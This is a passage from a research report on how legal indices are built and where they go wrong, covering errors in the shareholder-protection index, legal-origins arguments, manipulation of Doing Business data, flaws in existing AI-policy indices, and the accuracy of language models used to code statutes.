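The finding on ownership is harder to judge. In the original sample of 39 countries, recoding makes almost no difference. An extra point still goes with a combined stake 3.9 percentage points smaller, compared with 3.8 before, and the result remains significant. It shrinks to 2.2 points and loses significance only when Spamann also adds Uruguay and Venezuela and switches to a newer measure of creditor rights. With the original scores, these changes have very little effect. Because the result loses significance only when they are combined with the recoding, Spamann's description of it as an apparent product of coding error seems too strong.

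A different test of ownership gives the critics better support. In countries with high original scores, 34% of large listed companies had no controlling shareholder under a strict definition of control, compared with 16% in the other countries. With the corrected scores, the figures are 25% and 24%. Under a looser definition, the gap with the corrected scores is larger but not statistically significant.

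Correcting the index affected later studies that had used it in different ways. One study of 20 emerging markets had found that those with weak shareholder protection suffered deeper currency falls in the Asian financial crisis of 1997. With corrected scores, the estimated effect is zero. Another had found that countries with stronger investor rights were better at moving capital into growing industries. In the simplest version of that analysis, the relationship became stronger after the correction. Coding errors can hide a real relationship as well as create a false one, so nobody could have known which findings would survive until the work was redone.

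### The rebuilt index

Djankov and colleagues accepted most of Spamann's corrections but redefined several items. Common-law countries regained their lead, and the index was again linked to stock-market size, but not to ownership or the Asian crisis.

Two of the new definitions account for much of the difference. Under the new rule on share blocking, a country loses the point only if its law explicitly mentions the practice. A country whose law lets companies put almost anything in their charters keeps the point, even though companies there may block shares too. Spamann objects that this scores the wording of the law instead of its content.

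The new item on oppressed minorities measures whether shareholders can challenge decisions that are "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive". Those terms come from English company law, where lawyers have interpreted them in very different ways. Some interpretations are so narrow that the right hardly matters for a listed company. Nobody can reproduce the scores without a codebook specifying which interpretation to use.

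The corrected and rebuilt indices are meant to measure the same six protections and have a correlation of 0.67, but only one supports the view that common law protects shareholders better. Djankov and colleagues also chose their definitions after the first recoding had circulated, so readers can't rule out that the earlier results influenced the choice. Publishing the codebook before scoring any country would have removed that doubt.

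Djankov and colleagues' stronger reply was a new index that did not depend on the old items. They gave law firms in 72 countries a specific case of self-dealing, in which insiders use their control of a company to enrich themselves through a transaction. The firms reported what disclosure and approval their country's law required in 2003, and how shareholders could sue. This index predicted several stock-market outcomes, generally better than the antidirector index had.

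Spamann accepts that the anti-self-dealing index correlates strongly with the size of stock markets, though not with dispersed ownership once the regression includes the usual controls. The correlation with market size may mean that rules against self-dealing matter for stock markets and voting procedures do not, or that countries with large stock markets are more likely to adopt rules against self-dealing.

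### Whose rules became the yardstick

La Porta and colleagues chose rules that observers of corporate governance considered basic. Several of the observers they cite were American, including the American Bar Association and Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. This invites the charge of home bias, that scoring countries on questions from one country's debates will credit that country's solutions and miss those used elsewhere. German companies, for example, have a separate supervisory board to oversee the managers, but La Porta and colleagues left board structure out because they could not tell which structure favoured shareholders.

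Under consistent coding, the corrected scores are 4 for Germany and 2 for the United States, the lowest in the sample. The six items therefore do not favour American law by themselves. Inconsistent scoring seems to have given the United States most of its advantage.

Critics also say the index ignores functional equivalents, meaning rules that protect shareholders by other means. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Greece and Uruguay required companies to pay out between 20% and 50% of their profits as dividends, which protects small shareholders by leaving insiders less money to misuse. La Porta and colleagues recorded this rule and described it as a possible substitute for other protections, but gave it no points. If it had counted as a seventh item, the average for French-law countries would have risen from 2.33 to 2.62, while the common-law average would have stayed at 4.00. This omission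 therefore cannot explain much of the original gap, although the French-law countries may have had other substitutes that nobody recorded.

The Cambridge researchers designed their own shareholder index partly to avoid these problems. In *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development*, Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2009) replaced items tied to particular countries with general descriptions of what a rule does, and drew on a wider range of legal sources. The self-dealing case has a similar advantage, because a lawyer can report any protection that applies to the transaction, whatever it is called.

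The original mistake could easily recur in AI indices. The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before some high-risk systems reach the market. If an index gave credit only for laws that use that term, a country whose medical regulator must approve diagnostic software would get none.

### Legal families and colonial history

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show that law causes markets to grow, because a country with many small investors may pass laws to protect them. La Porta and colleagues relied on legal families to solve this problem. Most countries received their legal system through conquest or colonisation, so they did not choose common law or French law with their future stock market in mind. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, likewise argues that because the spread of legal systems was largely involuntary, researchers can treat it as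 an outside event and study its consequences.

The argument also assumes that colonial powers did not affect stock markets in other ways. Britain and France brought schools, trade links and administrations to their colonies, along with courts. The places they colonised also differed. *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the places Britain colonised were already richer at the time of colonisation than those France colonised.

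That evidence comes from a 2011 study by Daniel Klerman, Paul Mahoney, Spamann and Mark Weinstein. Legal family and coloniser usually coincide, so they used the exceptions, such as colonies that had French-style law though France never ruled them. They found that colonial history explained economic growth better than legal family did. Their results for other outcomes were mixed.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer answered a decade of criticism in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (2008). By then, researchers had linked legal families to many things besides shareholder law, including the regulation of new businesses, labour law and the independence of judges. Errors in one index are unlikely to explain all these findings. But their breadth also makes legal family less useful for isolating the effect of any one law. If common-law countries also have more independent courts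 and lighter regulation, either could explain their larger stock markets.

It is also uncertain whether legal families still shape new laws. Bradford and colleagues tested this with detailed codings of property law, which is old, and antitrust law, which most countries adopted after 1990. They compared 91 countries in all 4,095 possible pairs, measuring how closely each pair's answers matched on 170 yes-or-no questions about property and 91 about antitrust. They compared individual answers rather than total scores because two countries can each satisfy two items out of four and have no rule in common.

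The average correlation between two countries' property laws was 0.34 when they shared a legal family and 0.27 when they did not. The average for antitrust laws was 0.43 in both cases. Controlling for distance and shared borders did not change the conclusion. Bradford and colleagues suggest that countries writing antitrust laws copied the European Union and the United States, whatever their own legal tradition.

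AI law is even newer, and lawmakers can also copy prominent foreign models. Legal family is therefore unlikely to predict much about a country's AI regime, so researchers will need another way to separate the effect of AI law from its causes.

### Scores that change over time

The original index scored each country's law at a single point in time, so it could not show what happens after a country changes its law. The Cambridge team therefore scored shareholder law year by year in developed and developing countries.

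Armour and colleagues compared changes in shareholder law with later changes in the value of the stock market, the volume of trading and the number of listed companies. They controlled for legal family, economic development and the World Bank's rule-of-law index, and found no evidence that strengthening shareholder law had a long-run effect on stock markets. They suggest that some laws may have protected shareholders too much, and that rules copied from abroad may not have worked as they did in their original countries.

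A later study gives reason to doubt that stronger shareholder protection makes stock markets grow. In *Is There a Relationship Between Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development?*, Deakin, Sarkar and Siems (2018) examined 28 countries that had strengthened shareholder rights from the mid-1990s. They found weak and inconsistent evidence that the reforms increased stock market value and trading, and a negative effect on the number of listed companies. The evidence that growing stock markets led to new shareholder laws was stronger. If they did, part of the correlation in the 1990s data may be due to markets influencing law.

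The Cambridge results are mixed. In *An End to Consensus?*, Deakin, Sarkar and Singh report that stronger shareholder protection contributed to stock-market growth in common-law countries and in developing countries, but not in civil-law countries. They also found that financial development prompted legal change in developing countries. These results therefore do not support a general claim that shareholder law has no effect. The effect may depend on courts, investors and other institutions that a civil-law country does not acquire by copying a statute.

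A single country's history can also count against a theory. Spamann cites the legal historian Brian Cheffins, who argues that company ownership in one country became widely dispersed while the law gave investors little protection. This suggests that dispersed ownership does not require strong shareholder law, even if such law helps.

### Staff and budgets

La Porta and colleagues also measured enforcement, using ratings of corruption, judicial efficiency and the rule of law that commercial risk agencies had compiled for foreign investors. They found that French-law countries tended to have weaker enforcement as well as weaker rules, so strict enforcement did not generally make up for weak rules there. However, these ratings describe conditions in a country as a whole and do not show whether anyone polices its stock market.

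The dispute sharpened after three of the four economists published *What Works in Securities Laws?* in 2006. They found that disclosure rules and investors' ability to sue were associated with larger stock markets, and that public enforcement mattered much less. But they had measured public enforcement mainly by the regulator's formal legal powers, and a regulator can have wide powers but too few staff to use them.

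The law professor John Coffee (2007) argued that the United States enforced securities law with unusual intensity, a difference that comparing legal texts would miss. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe (2009) then measured regulators' budgets relative to the economy and their staff relative to the population. Public enforcement measured this way was associated with deeper markets about as strongly as disclosure rules were, and more strongly than rules on private lawsuits were. This change of measure reversed the earlier finding, which was based on a score for regulators' powers on paper.

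Their evidence has its own weakness, because a country with a large stock market can afford a large regulator. It still suggests that anyone measuring the enforcement of AI law should count the regulator's staff as well as its investigations and fines.

### What happened when governments wanted a better score

Shareholder-protection scores eventually reached policymakers. According to Deakin, Sarkar and Siems, the belief that stronger investor rights improve financial results became a mainstay of the World Bank's Doing Business reports and of many national reform programmes. Doing Business ranked most of the world's economies every year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its indicator for minority investors used the self-dealing case that Djankov and colleagues had developed.

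Governments began to set targets for their rank. In May 2012, President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. A target like this can lead to useful reforms, but it also gives a government a reason to change only what the index measures. The score then rises faster than conditions for companies improve, and a regression that uses the score will understate the effect of sincere reform.

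Altering a country's data can raise its ranking faster than changing its law. In August 2020 the World Bank paused Doing Business after staff reported irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its September 2021 report, WilmerHale concluded that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, at a time when the bank wanted China's support for an increase in its capital. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th. The bank's chief executive at the time of the changes rejected the report's account. The bank ended the series in the same month as the report.

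Spamann found careless and inconsistent coding in the antidirector index, whereas WilmerHale described people choosing data with a particular rank in mind. Both problems arise more easily when a score depends on judgement and outsiders cannot see the evidence behind it. Ranking countries adds to the temptation to manipulate scores, because many countries in the middle have nearly equal scores, and a few revised answers can move one of them several places.

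The World Bank published the first edition of Business Ready (B-READY), its successor to Doing Business, in October 2024. It covered 50 economies and gave no overall ranking, so governments had no single position to aim for. B-READY separately scores the rules, the public services that support them, and how well both work in practice. For the last part, it relies heavily on company surveys, whereas Doing Business mostly asked experts about standard cases. The bank also publishes the underlying data so that others can recalculate the scores.

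These changes make it harder to alter a result without anyone noticing, but governments can still press for better scores on individual topics. An AI index would face the same pressure once ministers began to quote it, and AI companies would have their own reasons to want a country's rules to look strict or light. Keeping the old scores, as Prabhakar and colleagues require, would at least let outsiders spot a change that no new law explains.

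## Existing indices of AI policy and what they measure

Several organisations already count, classify or rank national AI policies, so a researcher may not need to build a law score from scratch. A measure used in a regression should describe the law rather than its consequences, cover enough jurisdictions, and be based on the same questions in several years. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of national capacities, such as research output, skills and infrastructure, from indices of governance, ethics and democratic values. Only the governance indices are plausible law scores, and several of them also measure things other than law.

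### Counting laws

Stanford HAI publishes a yearly count of AI laws, but it has changed its method. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the legislation of 116 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" and found 204 laws passed between 2016 and 2024. The 2026 edition took its data from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital-policy changes, and covered only the G20 countries. The new count uses automated searches for several terms, including "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026).

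Under both methods, an omnibus act counts once, no matter how many AI provisions it contains. The US Congress puts many of its AI provisions into the annual National Defense Authorization Act, so each year's act adds one to the US total, while a country that passed the same provisions as ten separate acts would add ten to its own total.

The 2025 edition of Stanford's count includes a Belgian royal decree that set up an advisory committee on AI, and a French law that mentions AI as a tool for detecting online piracy. Each adds as much to a country's total as a general statute like South Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU's AI Act adds nothing to any member state's total, because Stanford HAI counted only national laws, though it hoped to add supranational ones later. In that edition, Portugal has 20 laws and Germany has four, although the AI Act applies in both.

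Some of the laws have opposing aims. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects people's right to use computing resources for lawful AI activities without undue restriction, but it has the same value in a count of AI-related state laws as an act that restricts AI. If restrictive laws reduced investment and permissive laws raised it, the estimated effect of one more law could be close to zero even though both kinds had large effects.

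The change of method between the two editions also complicates building a time series. The table compares the running totals for nine countries that appear in both.

| Country | 2025 edition: laws passed 2016–2024 | 2026 edition: laws passed 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
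| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

A country's running total can fall only if it repeals laws, yet five of these totals fell. The increases are also inconsistent, because the totals for South Korea, France, Germany and Japan rose by 12 laws combined, but the 2026 edition records only 11 new laws in the whole G20 in 2025.

If the two editions were joined, the change in method would look like a change in law. Russia would seem to have scrapped three-quarters of its AI laws, and the yearly total would drop from 40 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Year fixed effects would not correct this, because they remove only a shift that is the same for every country, and here the shift was about −15 for Russia and +6 for Japan. Stanford HAI warns of the change in a footnote, and the safe course is to take every year from a single edition.

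The counts for the American states don't seem to have this problem. No state's total fell between the editions, and the increases add up to 151, which nearly matches the 150 laws that Stanford HAI reports for 2025. The state counts still have all the faults of counting, but a change in them probably reflects a change in the law.

### Classifying laws by subject

In the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection run from two American universities, annotators split omnibus acts such as the National Defense Authorization Act into their distinct AI provisions (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*). They read each document or part and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks and harms the text addresses, the tools it uses, the incentives to comply, and the sectors it mentions. This makes AGORA much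 more informative than a count of laws, though the number of entries for a country depends on how finely the annotators divided its laws.

A second annotator reviews every document in AGORA. To test reliability, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement between the pairs, corrected for chance, was 0.83 overall (1 is perfect), but it ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes, so anyone using AGORA should check the reliability of the codes they need.

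AGORA has no score for strictness. The code for "evaluation" applies whether a document requires or only encourages companies to test their systems. A researcher could look for documents that also have a code for penalties, but the annotators code most documents as a whole, so the penalty might belong to a different duty. To score the laws, a researcher would have to go back to the texts, which AGORA includes.

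AGORA's coverage is also uneven. In July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully coded documents were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The collection has kept growing, but a country's low total may still only mean that nobody has coded its laws yet. Arnold and colleagues exclude general laws that predate modern machine learning, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but include later guidance that applies those laws to AI. AGORA would best suit a study of the American states, because the team made complete coverage of federal and state statutes a priority.

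### Scoring responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI uses original research and covers far more countries. Its second edition came out in 2026, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises it. The Center, a South African think tank, hired one local expert in each of 135 countries, and together they collected more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025.

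The index has three pillars: AI Policy, Civil Society Engagement and Enabling Conditions. AI Policy covers laws, regulations and other policies, along with their implementation. A country's total could rise because campaign groups became more active, even if its law stayed the same, so the total is a poor measure of its law.

The underlying data are more promising because the Center recorded the existence of a policy framework separately from evidence that anyone had implemented it. It found such evidence in 55% of cases. It also recorded whether frameworks were legally binding, and 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks were not. A researcher could build a law score from the binding frameworks alone and use implementation as a separate variable.

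A regression that uses these scores would need to control for national income. The average score is 55 in the Global North, which is mostly rich countries, and 27 in the Global South, so almost anything that richer countries have more of, including AI investment, will correlate with the scores.

The AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index, from a Beijing team led by the AI researcher Yi Zeng, is harder to use. Its 2025 edition covers 40 countries with 43 indicators. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes it as a comparative snapshot of legal frameworks, institutional capacity and societal safeguards. The index also scores how developed a country's AI is, because its designers hold that the level of governance should match the level of development. That principle may be sensible for advising governments,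 but it puts the size of the AI sector into the score, which is a problem for a regression.

The AGILE team fills in missing data using past trends and the correlations between indicators. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it could create a false result in a study of investment. If a country's legal indicator were missing and the team estimated it from the country's research output, the "law" score would partly measure research. Researchers should drop these estimates before running a regression.

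### Scoring regulation directly

Comparitech, a consumer-technology website, published something closer to a leximetric index in early 2026. Comparitech's *AI legislation* scores 178 countries out of 14, using a short list of rules:

- A country gets 2 points for an enacted national AI law or 1 for a proposed one, and 1 more for supplementary legislation.
- It gets 1 point each for provisions on deepfakes, children, a regulator, copyrighted training data, risk levels, penalties and bias.
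- Environmental and worker protections earn up to 2 points each, depending on how developed or direct they are.

Most of these items concern the content of the law, and anyone can see what earns a point. But Comparitech did not apply the rules consistently. It says it left out laws from before the AI era, yet it gave the United States a point for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. France received a supplementary point for criminalising some deepfakes. Italy did not receive one, although Comparitech describes Italy's 2025 AI law, which requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. Comparitech also states in its headline findings that no country has addressed the environmental impact of AI, but it credits the EU countries, Vietnam and Kazakhstan for doing so.

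These are the same kinds of mistakes Spamann found in the antidirector index, and a codebook with cited provisions would have exposed them. The scores also vary little where the data are richest. All 27 EU members have 12 or 13 points, so statistically they are close to one observation.

The *AI Regulation Map* covers more countries, 196 in all, and is updated monthly by its creator, Ria, a software engineer in Chile. Ria explains that the AI model Claude does the research and assigns the scores. Each country receives a score from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and each dimension is the average of four sub-indicators with written definitions. A "maturity index" averages the scores for regulation status, the range of policy instruments and the level of enforcement. Ria excludes the other two dimensions, where authority sits and who takes part in policymaking, because they describe how a country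 governs, not how well.

The separate score for regulation status most resembles a law score. The maturity index would be a worse choice, because a country could raise it by enforcing an unchanged law more strictly. Nobody has audited the scores, and Ria acknowledges that the model can misread or miss documents, particularly in other languages.

### Measuring governments and industries

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars. One pillar, Policy Capacity, measures how far a government can design and implement effective AI policies in line with a clear national vision, according to a summary by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank. Egypt, the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia all scored a perfect 100 on it, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.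 The United Kingdom did so without a general AI law, so a high score does not show that a country's law imposes binding duties.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has a narrower measure of state capacity. It scores how well prepared central governments are to use AI themselves, based on their answers to a survey. Germany and the United States did not take part, so they have no 2025 score. A researcher could use the measure to control for a government's ability to carry out its AI policies, but the analysis would have to exclude the United States, which has the largest AI industry.

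The Global AI Index from WITSA, an international association of technology-industry groups, scored 105 economies on 83 indicators of AI capability (WITSA, 2026). One of its seven pillars, Entrepreneurship, is very nearly a measure of AI investment, because it covers the formation of AI companies and the capital available to them.

The table breaks down what the main indices measure. "Enforcement" means what authorities do in practice, so a penalty written into a law counts as legal content.

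| Index | Legal content | Enforcement or implementation | State capacity | Industry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index count | Number of laws | No | No | No |
| AGORA | Subjects, tools and incentives | No | No | No |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Policy frameworks, with legal force recorded | Evidence of implementation | Partly, through Enabling Conditions | No separate pillar |
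| AGILE Index | Governance instruments | Governance effectiveness | Governance environment | Level of AI development |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Governance pillar, including principles | Public-sector use of AI, not enforcement | Policy Capacity and infrastructure | Development and Diffusion |
| Comparitech | Eleven scored metrics | No | No | No |
| AI Regulation Map | Regulation status and range of instruments | Enforcement level | No | No |
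| WITSA Global AI Index | Not its focus | No | Partly | Entrepreneurship and other pillars |

### When the outcome is already in the score

A researcher can't explain investment with an index that includes industry strength, because investment is already part of the index. Suppose two countries have identical AI laws, and each scores 60 for its laws. Country A attracts a lot of AI investment and scores 90 for industry, while country B attracts little and scores 10. If the index averages the two parts, A gets 75 and B gets 35. A researcher comparing index scores with investment would find that the country with apparently better governance attracts more investment, even though the two countries have the same laws.

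The distortion can be large. Suppose that across many countries the law score and the industry score are unrelated and equally spread out, that the industry score simply records investment, and that the law has no effect on it. If industry makes up half the index, the correlation between the index and investment is:

**0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71**

That correlation comes entirely from how the index is built, though many economists would consider it strong. If industry makes up a quarter of the index, the correlation is still about 0.32. Controlling for the industry score doesn't help, because that score is the outcome the researcher is trying to explain.

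This applies to the readiness rankings as well as to WITSA's index. *Data Critique*, a review of earlier editions of the Government AI Readiness Index, reports that their sources included a World Economic Forum survey of executives and Dealroom, which sells data on startups and their funding. A study of investment that used those editions to score laws would have some market data in both the scores and the outcome.

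Studies of other outcomes have the same problem. Countries with large AI industries probably have more AI incidents because they use more AI. An index that gives higher scores for a large industry would then make well-governed countries look more dangerous. The 2025 readiness index also has a pillar for public-sector adoption of AI, so researchers cannot fairly use it to test whether policy changes how governments use AI. In both cases, researchers can avoid the problem by using only the items about law, if the publisher releases them separately.

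### Four countries across three measures

France, the United States, South Korea and China come out in a different order on each measure that covers them.

| Country | Laws counted, 2016–2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 (out of 100) | Comparitech (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 70.32 | 13 |
| United States | 25 | 53.34 | 4 |
| South Korea | 17 | 47.69 | 10 |
| China | 1 | 43.58 | Below 10 |

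The United States has the most laws but the lowest Comparitech score of the three countries with a published figure. Congress has passed many acts that touch on AI, and each one adds to the count. Comparitech gives credit mainly for what a national AI law contains, and the United States has no such law, so the country misses the points for a regulator, risk levels, training data, penalties and bias. Comparitech also leaves out state law, which contains most of the binding American rules.

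EU rules account for 12 of the 13 points in France's high Comparitech score. France's total of ten in the law count comes from national legislation, so the two figures measure almost entirely different rules.

South Korea's position depends heavily on an index's cutoff date. Comparitech scored it after the AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The evidence for the Global Index on Responsible AI stops in September 2025, when the Act had passed but did not yet apply, so there could have been little implementation to record. This may partly explain why South Korea scores below the United States on that index, despite having a general AI law. The index's breadth may be another reason, since it also gives credit for non-binding policy and an active civil society.

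China has only one law in the count because it regulates AI through administrative measures. Its low score on the Global Index on Responsible AI probably has a different cause. The Global Center on AI Governance derived the index's indicators from international commitments on human rights and ethics, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI, and one of the index's three pillars concerns civil society. A country could regulate AI companies strictly and still score poorly on these indicators.

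Smaller countries' positions can differ even more between indices. Norway leads the Global Index on Responsible AI with 74.66, but it is outside the EU and is not among the countries that Comparitech gives 10 points or more. Comparitech gives Kazakhstan 11 points, one more than South Korea, for a law that broadly follows the EU's. A researcher who used that score would treat Kazakhstan as one of the most heavily regulated countries in the sample. In the 2025 readiness index, however, it ranks below Egypt, at 60th of 195 according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking*.

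These indices can disagree without any of them being wrong because they measure different things, so a study's result could depend on which one the researcher picked. Before looking at the outcome data, anyone testing an AI law should choose the individual index items that match the suspected effect.

### Which indices have comparable years

Panel data require scores that are comparable from year to year, and few of these indices provide them. The law counts are comparable within a single edition. The 2026 edition of the AI Index uses one method for ten years of figures on the G20 countries, and the state counts cover the same period. AGORA's documents are dated, so researchers can also build a yearly series from them, at least for US federal law since 2020.

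The 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index is not directly comparable with the many editions before it. The 2024 edition rated 188 countries using 40 indicators in three pillars, as the Tashkent Times reported. For 2025, Oxford Insights raised the number of indicators to 69, replaced the three pillars with six, and changed the index's guiding question. ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* describes a shift from asking how prepared a government is to use AI in public services to asking how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. Egypt's score rose from 55.6 to 57.5 between the two editions, but the totals alone don't show whether Egypt improved or the new questions suited it better.

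The Global Index on Responsible AI has two editions. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* reports that the first covered 138 countries from November 2021 to November 2023, so the second covers the period after that. The Global Center on AI Governance changed the index's dimensions and pillars between editions. The Netherlands fell from first place (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) to fifth in 2026, which may reflect the new structure as much as the Dutch government's actions.

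Individual topics are easier to compare than the totals. The Center reports that the average number of topics covered by national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. Still, the topic counts do not match exactly between editions. The second edition lists 55 countries with frameworks on gender and AI, 29 of them new, which implies 26 in the first edition, but the Center reported 24 at the time. Although the difference is small, a researcher would need to know whether two countries had been rescored.

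The AGILE Index grew from 14 countries and 39 indicators in its first edition to 40 countries and 43 indicators in 2025, so at most 14 countries have scores from both editions. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, has rated countries since 2021 on how well their AI policies and practices fit democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* started with 30 countries and 12 metrics. It is one of the longer-running governance assessments, though its ratings combine law with practice. Comparitech's published scores cover a single date.

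The AI Regulation Map has the most frequent data, but the meaning of its scores changes over time. A score of 5 represents the global frontier at the time of scoring, as set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions. If the EU adopted stricter rules, a country with unchanged law could drop from 4 to 3, which would look like deregulation in a regression. Giving each month its own constant would correct the error only if every country dropped by the same amount, and a country already at 1 cannot drop at all.

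This fault may be repairable, because Ria keeps every monthly snapshot and publishes the legal descriptions and sources along with the scores. Someone could take the definitions from one month and use them to rescore the records from every other month.

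## Coding laws with language models, and the effect of coding errors

Keeping an index consistent over many years takes a lot of legal reading. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) describes how the US Department of Labor compares the states' laws on unemployment insurance. For this one area of law, about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on more than 100 points of law and produce 200 pages of tables.

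Large language models can do parts of this work much faster than people. Researchers use them to find provisions in long statutes, translate foreign texts and propose scores, which people then check. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used four models to score twelve countries in a few hours. The roughly 1,600 requests cost about $15 in total, and at that price most of the cost of an index is in checking it.

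### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used a language model to help code rules on general-purpose AI. They define middle powers as jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models. This definition excludes the United States and China. The sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya.

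The team looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing risks to a whole sector or society, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded the original wording, how firm that wording is, who has to act, and the legal status of the document. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence".

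The AI model Claude Opus located candidate provisions and proposed a value for each field. A researcher compared every field with the primary text and confirmed or corrected it. The team extracted 116 of the 587 records by hand, 373 with the model's help, and 98 from translated text, also with the model's help. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough, so Claude and a second model, Mistral, translated those texts and then translated them back. People reviewed any important differences. Outside experts checked the findings for all twenty jurisdictions, and their judgment overrode the model's output.

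This is much more checking than most indices describe. But the researchers saw the model's proposed value before judging for themselves, which makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake. Spamann blamed a similar procedure for how few errors local lawyers caught in the shareholder index. Checking the provisions that the model proposed also doesn't find any that it missed.

The mapping found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Like a count of laws, a count of provisions can mislead:

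- The United Kingdom has 44 provisions. Twelve are binding, but none of those puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.
- Japan has 25 provisions and none is binding, though a Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".
- South Korea has only 16, but it is the one jurisdiction outside the EU whose own binding law runs from a definition of these models to duties to assess and evaluate them.
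- Across the whole sample, 27 provisions concern reporting serious incidents, and only three of them state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Even a carefully checked dataset can be summarised wrongly. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list one in Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. Someone who coded South Korea from the abstract would miss this duty.

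Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's full coverage. The data describe the law only as it stood on 30 July 2026.

### Two yearly measures of data law

Researchers have already used language models to build yearly scores for a related area of law, the rules on sending data abroad. *Regulatory Risk as a Financial Factor* introduces the Data Localization and Restriction Index, which is based on 218 legal documents and covers 417 country-years between 2010 and 2023, equivalent to about 30 countries observed every year. A language model scores nine dimensions of each country's rules, and principal component analysis combines the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

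Principal component analysis takes the weights from the data. In its usual form, the combined score is:

**index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉**

Each *z* is a country's score on one dimension, rescaled so that all nine have the same spread. The procedure picks the weights *w* that make the index vary as much as possible across the observations, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Dimensions that tend to rise and fall together get large weights, while a rule that varies independently of the others gets a small one, even if it costs companies the most. Researchers don't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights don't measure how important each rule is, and adding new countries can change the scores of countries already in the index.

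The paper compares the index with foreign direct investment, the money that foreign companies put into businesses they own or control. It concludes that data rules "anchor" capital in developed countries and have no effect on investment in developing ones. It is hard to attribute either result to the law. The EU's main data-protection law took effect in all member states in 2018, so if many of the developed countries are EU members, much of the legal change in that group is this single event.

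*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) used a simpler measure for 158 countries. Claude Sonnet read each national law and placed it on an existing seven-level scale, from no rules on transfers to case-by-case approval of every transfer. The researchers then reduced the scale to whether a country's law was at least as strict as the EU's, a yes-or-no measure that is less affected when the model confuses neighbouring levels. Most countries showed no clear change in data-centre openings after passing such a law, but openings rose by about a third in countries with more consumer-facing industries.

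A human reviewer independently classified 20 randomly chosen laws and agreed with the model on all 20. This is encouraging, but with such a small sample, a model that misclassified one law in seven would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's two most different prompts (the written instructions to the model) produced the same yes-or-no result in only 86% of cases.

### Accuracy on statutes

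Hariri and Ho ran a much larger test by turning the Department of Labor's tables into LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment law with the lawyers' answers. They tested five models on the yes-or-no questions, giving them the five most relevant passages that a search tool found. Three of the models also answered from memory. Average accuracy was 54% from memory and 66% with the passages, and the best combination of model and search tool reached 72%. With the passages, the models found 81% of the provisions in the lawyers' tables, but 43% of the provisions they reported were not in those tables.

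The models' performance also varied by state, averaging 0.81 for Arkansas and 0.52 for Virginia on a combined measure of missed and false provisions, where 1 is perfect. A regression that used the models' coding would have much noisier data for some states than for others.

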